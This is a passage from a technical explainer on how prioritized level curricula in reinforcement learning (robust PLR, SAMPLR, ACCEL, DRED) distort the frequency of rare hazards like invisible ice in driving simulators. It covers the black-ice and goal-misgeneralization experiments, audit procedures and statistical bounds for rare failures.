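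Smaller weights reduce the variance but introduce bias. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, much like the correction exponent β in prioritized experience replay. With a power of 0.5, the effective sample size in the track example rises from one in 87,000 to about one in 390, but the weighted data has ice on 21 percent of tiles, more than three times the true rate.

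A better option for testing is to change fewer parts of each scenario. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, let simulated traffic behave naturally except for occasional adversarial maneuvers. This greatly reduces the test miles needed and keeps the estimate unbiased. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) explains that the method applies importance sampling only to the critical variables and leaves the rest at their natural frequencies. If the program changed the ice rate on only two of the 20 tiles, the mean squared weight would be about 3.1, and a million tracks would give an effective sample size of about 320,000, but the trainer would need to know which two tiles matter.

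As with OFFER, exact weights would make icy tracks count no more in training than they do under random sampling, another drawback that would remain even with unlimited data.

### How SAMPLR corrects each step

Jiang and colleagues' solution, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), keeps the car on the icy tracks that robust PLR selects but changes what it learns from each step. On a replayed track, it works as follows:

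1. The car drives the track with the ice that the curriculum selected.
2. At each step, the program combines the true ice frequencies with what the drive has revealed so far and calculates how likely ice is on the tiles ahead.
3. It copies the car's exact position and motion into a second simulator and redraws the ice on all unvisited tiles using those probabilities.
4. The car chooses an action, and the second simulator computes the resulting reward and next state.
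5. The program uses this fictitious transition to compute the TD error, which it uses to train the policy and score the track.
6. The car continues on the original track, and the program repeats the process at the next step.

The car therefore still gets into unusually icy situations, but it learns from outcomes drawn with their true probabilities. The program redraws the outcomes instead of reweighting them.

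In the driving experiment, each track has its own ice rate, which follows a beta distribution with a mean of 6.25 percent. After the car has visited some tiles, the expected rate on the remaining ones is

(1 + icy tiles) / (16 + icy tiles + dry tiles)

If five of the first ten tiles were icy, the program redraws the tiles ahead with an average ice rate of 6/26, or 23 percent. If all ten were dry, the rate is 3.8 percent. The first figure is well above 6.25 percent because early ice is evidence that the track is icy, but it is still less than half the rate on the first ten tiles.

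If training finds the best policy for these fictitious transitions, that policy is also best under the true frequencies for every history that occurs in training. Jiang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a curriculum that selects the levels with the highest regret. The policy is then within a small margin ε of the best achievable result on the histories from every level, however rare the level is.

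Training on random levels can guarantee only that the average shortfall is at most ε. If ε is 0.1 and one drive in 10,000 is icy, the policy could fall short by 1,000 on every icy drive and still keep the average within ε.

However, under SAMPLR's guarantee, whether a decision is correct depends on the probability of ice at that moment, not on whether ice is there. In the example at the start of this section, driving fast is still correct until the car has some evidence of ice, so the car will occasionally crash. The additional practice helps it respond after the first slip.

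To use SAMPLR, the trainer needs a second simulator that can be reset to any state, the true frequencies of the hidden conditions, and a curriculum that covers the same conditions as deployment. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a learned model could replace the second simulator and that the trainer could estimate the frequencies from samples. But they tested SAMPLR on the driving task with an exact simulator and exact frequencies, so the results don't show how well it tolerates errors in either. If the trainer assumes ice on one drive in 10,000 when the true rate is one in 100, SAMPLR will teach the car to drive fast. At the true rate, driving fast earns an average reward of 9.8, while driving slowly would earn 15.

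The guarantee also assumes that the policy can use the whole history. The driving network in the experiment processes one image at a time and has no memory, so it can't count the icy tiles it has passed. It must learn one response to bends that look similar on icy and dry tracks. Because the curriculum includes more icy histories than deployment does, the network may still train on somewhat too much ice.

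### The black-ice experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR on simulated racetracks with invisible ice. An icy tile has no friction, so the car can't accelerate or brake on it. The car earns reward for each new tile it reaches and loses a little reward at every step. They trained each method on random tracks for 5 million steps, with ten runs per method, and tested it on longer, more complex Formula 1 tracks.

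The mean returns and their standard errors were:

| Ice in the test | Random levels | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

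Under the true distribution, SAMPLR and naive grounding performed equally well, so the extra practice on ice didn't make the SAMPLR car too cautious. SAMPLR did better at higher ice rates. With ice on 40 percent of tiles, its return was about twice that of training on random levels, the next best method. At 60 percent and above, no method had a positive average return.

Jiang and colleagues report statistically significant improvements at 40, 60 and 80 percent ice, with p-values below 0.001 for the first two. The standard errors in the table suggest weaker evidence. SAMPLR's lead over random levels is about 2.4 standard errors at 40 percent, 2.6 at 60 percent and 1.5 at 80 percent.

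Robust PLR did worst in every test. It gave the car less ice per tile driven than random levels did (an exposure ratio below 1), so too much ice in training was not the cause. Jiang and colleagues think the car saw less ice because cars earn higher returns on ice-free tracks, and regret grows with the size of the returns. A car can lose more by driving badly on a fast, dry track than on an icy one where even the best driver makes little progress.

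A designer who used robust PLR to give the car more practice on ice would have given it less. Removing some icy tracks to prevent excessive caution would have made the problem worse.

SAMPLR trained the car on more ice than any other method, although it uses the same kind of score, possibly because it computes the score from fictitious transitions. These contain less ice than the track itself, so an icy track loses less of its potential return in the scoring.

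The three methods based on robust PLR made about half as many policy updates as training on random levels did, but running the second simulator increased SAMPLR's training time from about 24 hours to 42. As in the earlier racetrack tests, a crash carried no special penalty, so the results provide little evidence about severe accidents.

### Later corrections

SAMPLR needs the true frequencies, but a trainer may have only a sample of real levels. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) trains a generative model on such a sample to produce similar new levels. The agent practices mainly on the original levels at first, then gradually on more of the generated ones.

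They also propose the shift-induced gap, which is the agent's average return on levels sampled by the curriculum minus its average return on the original training levels sampled uniformly. If a car averages 15 on its curriculum and 8 on the original roads, the gap is 7. In one Procgen game, this gap accounted for the entire disadvantage of prioritizing levels by value error instead of sampling them uniformly.

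Garcin and colleagues tested DRED in small grid worlds where moss tends to be near the goal and lava far from it. The agent sees only adjacent tiles, so it needs these clues to find the goal. Starting from 512 example levels, DRED earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on new levels. On levels that were very unlikely to appear in the original sample, its solve rate was twice that of the next best method. ACCEL drifted from the target distribution even when it started with the same examples.

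This is encouraging for unusual combinations of familiar features, but not for a hazard that is missing from the sample. If one road in 10,000 is icy, a sample of 512 roads has a 5 percent chance of including an icy road. DRED still prioritizes levels by value error, so it reduces the distortion without removing it.

*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that changing a visible feature can also mislead an agent. In its version of Sokoban, a hidden variable determines both the color of a box and the reward for pushing it to the goal. Pushing a yellow box earns 10 and pushing a blue one loses 10, and the box is blue three-quarters of the time. If the curriculum paints every box yellow without changing the hidden variable, pushing a yellow box earns 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 on average. The agent learns never to push a box, although in the real game it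 should push the yellow ones. A driving curriculum could cause the same problem by switching on a frost warning at random, since the car would learn to ignore it.

Li and colleagues draw a diagram of which variables affect which and use it to restrict the curriculum. The program may change a feature only if any effect on later rewards comes through what the agent observes and does. PLR and three other curriculum methods failed in this game and in a maze with a similar hidden cause. With the restriction, all four learned both tasks and did better than direct training. But this rule would prohibit any change to the frequency of invisible ice, because the ice affects the reward without the car seeing it. SAMPLR allows that change and corrects for it, but it needs numerical frequencies, while the restriction needs only the diagram.

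Some recent training systems limit the distortion by keeping the original mix for part of training. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate computer interfaces, samples some tasks at the frequencies in its training collection and the rest from areas where the agent is weak. This guarantees some practice at the original frequencies, but it doesn't correct the overall frequencies. In the driving example, if half the selected roads have ice, fast driving remains the better choice only if selected roads make up less than about 1 percent of training.

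Splitting the emphasis between sampling and weighting can also keep the mix from becoming too extreme. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) compares two ways to emphasize difficult prompts when training a language model. The first samples each prompt in proportion to 1 divided by its success rate. The second uses the square root of that ratio for both the sampling rate and the weight. For a prompt with a 1 percent success rate, the first multiplies the number of samples by 100, while the second multiplies both the number of samples and their weight by 10. The two methods earned similar average reward per prompt, but the first eventually sampled too many failures and trained too little on easy prompts. Neither method restores the original frequencies, because both deliberately emphasize difficult prompts.

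The distortion can also change when only the agent changes. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a wide range of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, PLR kept giving high priority to levels with low learnability while the network's value predictions became less reliable. Limiting the size of the network's parameters and changing how it predicts values improved results with PLR, SFL and ACCEL, without any change to the rules for selecting levels. But those rules depend on the agent's performance, so a different network can receive a different mix of levels. A trainer who changes the network therefore needs to measure the share of icy roads again.

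## Checking whether rare hazards were brought up

Measuring the share of icy roads requires knowing which roads are icy. A trainer can plant hazards by adding labeled icy roads to the level generator at a known rate, without giving the labels to the agent or the sampler. If prioritization works as intended, the planted roads will make up a larger share of training than of the generator's output, which is the base distribution in this section.

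An audit could follow these steps:

1. Plant labeled hazards at several rates, such as one level in 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, with a separate training run for each rate.
2. Plant harmless but unpredictable levels, such as gravel roads, at the same rates.
3. Train one agent with prioritization and another with uniform sampling, using equal compute.
4. Log the exposure ratio of both kinds of planted level throughout training.
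5. Test both agents on new levels that no priority has selected, and report severe failures separately from the mean return.

If the exposure ratio of the gravel roads rises as much as that of the icy roads, the sampler is responding to unpredictability rather than danger. The planted runs are only for testing the method, because they distort the mix of roads and can make a car too cautious. The car for deployment needs a separate training run.

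### Following a hazard from the generator to the update

A hazard can drop out at several points before it affects the policy. A log of icy roads might look like this:

| Stage | Icy share | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Roads generated | 0.01% | 1 |
| Roads in the level buffer | 0.2% | 20 |
| Roads replayed | 0.05% | 5 |
| Driving steps used for training | 0.01% | 1 |

Here, icy roads score high enough to enter the buffer but rank too low to be replayed often. The car also crashes after 100 steps on each icy road instead of driving the usual 500, so the road supplies only a fifth as much training data. The share of training steps from icy roads hasn't changed, even though a count of replayed roads would show five times as much practice on ice. For experience replay, the log also needs a row for the hazards' share after importance weighting.

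Counts of sampled hazards are noisy when hazards are rare. At a rate of 0.00001, a million uniform draws contain about 10 hazards, give or take 3. The program can avoid this noise by summing the current sampling probabilities of all items labeled as hazards and dividing the total by their share under uniform sampling.

An average over the whole run can also be misleading. If the exposure ratio is 16 for the first tenth of training and 0.5 afterward, the average is about 2, even though for 90 percent of the run the car got half as much practice as uniform sampling would have given it.

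A comparison at equal compute should count the drives that a method such as robust PLR uses only for scoring. It is also useful to compare the prioritized agent with one trained on random levels from a generator whose ice rate matches the share of icy levels the prioritized agent received. If the second agent does just as well, the trainer can set the ice rate directly instead of scoring levels.

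### Two calculations for a reviewer

Replay can't select a hazard that the generator has never drawn. If a hazard has frequency f, the probability that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about e^(−nf) when f is small. For a frequency of 0.00001 and 100,000 draws, the probability is

0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such runs would therefore contain no example of the hazard, whatever the prioritization exponent, score or temperature. Another 37 percent would contain exactly one. A high exposure ratio in a run with only one example would mean the car practiced a single icy bend repeatedly, so the log should also count distinct hazards. A run needs about 3/f draws, or 300,000 here, for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one example.

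The second calculation is for a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, a car passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Li and Okhrin tested their driving agents on 75 held-out scenes. An agent with no severe failures in 75 independent tests could still have a failure rate of about 4 percent.

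The bound rises with each observed failure:

| Severe failures in n tests | 95% upper bound | Bound for 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% |

When crash counts are this low, a small difference between agents is weak evidence that one is safer. If the uniformly trained car crashes twice in 3,000 drives and the prioritized car never does, the two could easily be equally safe. If their crash rates were equal, two crashes would both involve the uniformly trained car a quarter of the time.

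Testing only on icy roads requires far fewer drives. If a car completes 3,000 icy drives without a severe failure, its failure rate on ice is probably below 0.1 percent. If ice occurs on one drive in 10,000, that corresponds to at most one severe failure on ice per 10 million drives. Showing this with ordinary drives would take 30 million drives. The test doesn't measure failures from other hazards, and the estimated limit depends on the assumed frequency of ice. If ice occurs on one drive in 100, the limit is a hundred times higher.

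The tests must also be independent and new to the agent. A thousand drives on one icy road reveal little about other icy roads. If the trainer used the test roads to choose a score or a saved version of the policy, the bound no longer holds. A worst-case test like the one in *No Regrets* can help find roads to inspect, but the failure rate on those roads isn't the failure rate in deployment.

### A test with rare levels at known rates

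*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports much of this audit for a different kind of rare level. It studies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for the wrong goal. This can happen when a simpler proxy goal leads to the same behavior as the true goal on almost every training level. Distinguishing levels are the few where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's true reward.

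They built three environments in which a simulated mouse moves through a maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is normally in the top-left corner. The proxy is to go to the corner, and distinguishing levels put the cheese elsewhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese normally lies on a dish. The proxy is to reach the dish, and distinguishing levels separate the two.
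- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting them all wastes time.

Distinguishing levels made up 0.001 to 10 percent of the training distribution, with additional runs at 0 and 100 percent. The methods compared included domain randomization, which trains on random levels from this fixed mix, and two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL. After training, the agents were tested on a separate set of random levels, nearly all of them distinguishing.

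Two theorems explain why regret might help. The first assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If distinguishing levels make up at most a fraction ε of training, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can meet this condition. It loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most ε.

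The same policy can do very badly in deployment. If a share h of deployment levels are distinguishing, and a policy that is perfect for the proxy can lose more than L on each of them, its average loss can be more than h · L. For example, if 0.1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that follows the proxy loses at most 0.001 on average in training. If every deployment level is distinguishing and L is 0.9, it can lose more than 0.9 on average in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy can be nearly optimal in training, but not that training will find it.

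Under the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average true return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is on. A single policy could then be optimal on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any level, and therefore at most ε on average. If the curriculum finds only levels whose regret is close to the highest, the guarantee weakens by the difference.

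Both the theory and the experiments assume that the reward correctly favors the true goal on the rare levels. This is a strong assumption for hazards because designers usually check rewards in common situations. If a simulator gives full reward for a lucky slide through an icy bend, extra practice on ice will teach the car to slide. A reviewer can check the rewards on planted hazards by hand before training.

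### What the regret-based methods found

In the experiments, agents trained with domain randomization learned the true goal only once distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish. At lower shares, the agents could still solve the mazes and did well on ordinary levels, but they had learned the wrong goal. On distinguishing levels, they headed for the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys.

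The regret-based methods usually gave distinguishing levels an exposure ratio above 1, and they learned the true goal at lower shares of those levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded at a share of 1 percent. But every practical method had to estimate regret from the agent's own attempts, and each failed below some share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried exact regret, which they calculated with a search algorithm that finds the best route through each maze. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three environments at a share of 0.001 percent.

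ACCEL did this with very few examples. In the cheese mazes, the reported settings imply that it generated about 1.6 million new levels per run. At the lowest share of distinguishing levels, only about 16 of those would be distinguishing. ACCEL could edit the walls and the mouse's starting position in these levels, which gave the agent many variations to practice on, while Robust PLR could only replay the levels it had drawn.

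In these runs, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL learned the true goal even though the generator never produced a distinguishing level. A trainer who can't raise the generator's ice rate might still give the agent practice on ice by letting the editor add it.

Every method in the comparison had the same number of training steps, but not the same compute. Runs in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes with the regret-based methods and 40 with domain randomization, because scoring requires extra attempts. A much longer run in Cheese on a Dish tested whether this difference mattered. When 0.1 percent of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually learned the true goal as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it was still less robust after 1,500 million steps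 than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The thresholds of 1 and 10 percent aren't general rules. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish in six channels and the cheese in only one, which made the dish, the proxy, easier to learn. With one channel for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. The study shows that regret can bring up rare levels, but it didn't test severe losses, because failure only meant a missed reward.

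Choosing the levels with the lowest returns didn't work. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the levels in the resulting buffer, compared with 18 percent of ordinary levels from the generator. The agents did poorly even on ordinary levels.

### Why regret found the cheese but missed the ice

On the black-ice racetracks, robust PLR exposed the car to less ice than random sampling did. One likely reason the results differ is how much the attainable return varies between levels.

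In the cheese mazes, the best possible return hardly varies between levels. Each step reduces the reward by only 0.1 percent, so cheese 20 steps away gives a return of 0.98 and cheese 60 steps away gives 0.94. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret close to 0 on an ordinary level and close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so high regret identifies the rare levels.

The best possible return varies much more across the racetracks. Suppose it is 600 on a dry track and 100 on an icy one. A car that gets 480 on the dry track and 0 on the icy one has a regret of 120 on the dry track and 100 on the icy one. A curriculum based on regret would choose the dry track, even though the car drives it fairly well and fails completely on ice.

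A crash penalty of 1,000 would reverse the order, because the regret on the icy track would be 1,100 if the car crashed where a better driver would have finished. Regret prioritizes a hazard only when the avoidable loss there is larger than elsewhere. A trainer can check this before training by comparing a careless policy with a good scripted driver on ordinary levels and levels with planted hazards. If regret isn't higher on the hazard levels, the score needs a separate cost term, as in cost-based replay priorities.

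An error in estimating the attainable return can cause the same problem, as it did in Keys and Chests. The mouse can open at most three chests on either kind of level, because one kind has only three keys and the other, the distinguishing levels, has only three chests. But the practical method, like MaxMC, estimated the attainable return from the agent's best past attempt. The mouse is much less likely to open chests by chance when there are so few, so the estimate was too low on distinguishing levels.

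As a result, the practical methods did not reliably give those levels extra practice, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Its edits probably made this worse by filling the buffer with variations of levels the estimate had wrongly favored. ACCEL succeeded in the same environment when it used exact regret.

Unlike the mouse, which sees the whole maze, the car can't see black ice. When part of the level is hidden from the agent, the second theorem's guarantee weakens by the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the lowest achievable regret in deployment. In the earlier example with invisible ice in one of two lanes, that difference is 510 if the car is deployed on ordinary roads where a good driver has no regret.

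### Reporting severe failures separately

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy, so it puts a slow drive and a crash on the same scale. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other points of comparison. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected return of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, and it is typically far lower. An agent that performs below the baseline does harm, and the harm becomes more catastrophic as its performance approaches the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but not far enough to count as a catastrophe.

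Suppose leaving the car parked has a return of 0 and the best possible return is 20. Driving slowly for a return of 15 is worse than the best but better than not driving, while a crash at −1,000 is far below the baseline of 0. But Marklund and colleagues define performance as an average, which can stay high despite rare disasters. A car that returns 20 on most drives and crashes on one in 10,000 still averages about 19.9. A reviewer therefore needs to apply the threshold to individual drives and set it before seeing the results.

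Driving experiments by Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) show why the separate count matters. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, they trained simulated cars on recorded traffic scenes, using either uniform sampling or PLR with one of seven scores. A car succeeded if it came within 2 meters of its goal. Collisions did not end the episode, so a car could crash and still succeed. With 1,000 training scenes, PLR reached a 99 percent success rate a billion steps earlier than uniform sampling and took 77 percent less time.

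Training settings that did well on success rate sometimes did worse on collision and off-road rates. In one comparison, a level buffer that held only the 100 highest-scoring scenes was among the fastest to reach high success rates, but its cars had higher collision and off-road rates for the first 600 policy updates. Koprulu and colleagues explain that the smaller buffer gave less practice on the wider range of scenes where the remaining safety failures occurred. A team that stopped training during this period based on success rate alone could have chosen the less safe car. By 1,000 updates, collision and off-road rates were close to zero with every buffer setting.

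Their recommended settings also prioritize much less strongly than the original PLR. The buffer holds every training scene, and the temperature is 2 or 4 instead of 0.1. With 1,000 scenes, the top-ranked scene gets about 16 times its uniform share of the score-based replays at temperature 2 and about 4 times at temperature 4, so a hazard's exposure ratio can't be much higher than that.

The near-zero collision rates are weak evidence about rare crashes. The smallest test set had 150 scenes, so even a result with no collisions would leave an upper bound of about 2 percent on the collision rate per scene. Each scene has up to 64 controlled cars, but they affect one another, so they don't count as independent tests. The goals in the test scenes were also only about one second of driving ahead, which left little time for anything to go wrong.

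A separate evaluation compared the cars' behavior with that of recorded drivers. When one trained car drove among recorded traffic, its off-road score was 0.80 after uniform sampling and between 0.42 and 0.65 after PLR. Exact replays of the recorded drives score 0.999. Koprulu and colleagues attribute the gap to uniform sampling staying closer to the recorded data. The gap may also mean that cars trained with PLR left the road more often, which would have been unlikely to show up in the short test.

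In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) adapted ACCEL to generate and edit traffic scenes for a car that drives from camera images. They report success rates 9 percent higher in light traffic and 21 percent higher in dense traffic than the comparison methods achieved, but a success rate doesn't distinguish crashes from late arrivals.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so a small test set can reveal more about them. Li and Okhrin counted moments when a car was less than two seconds from a collision and the estimated risk to others was above 0.25. Their ethical agent with prioritized replay had three isolated cases, fewer than the same agent without prioritization. In one left turn across traffic, an agent trained without a risk cost came within 0.4 seconds of a collision but didn't crash, so a crash count would have missed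 the danger.

If even near misses are too rare to count, a reviewer can return to importance sampling to test the finished policy. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) train an adversary that controls the chance events in the simulator while the policy stays fixed. The adversary makes each event more likely in proportion to how much it raises the estimated probability of failure. If the car has a 1 percent chance of failing and a gust would raise it to 20 percent, the adversary makes the gust 20 times as likely. An importance weight of 1/20 then corrects the estimate.

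In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, this method needed 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary random testing. That is about 35 times fewer episodes, but only about 9 times fewer simulation steps, because the adversary's episodes lasted longer. Like OFFER, the method needs a simulator with adjustable chance events and known probabilities. Xu and colleagues counted both getting stuck and entering lava as failures, so a reviewer who wants the probability of a severe failure would have to define entering lava as a separate event and estimate its probability.
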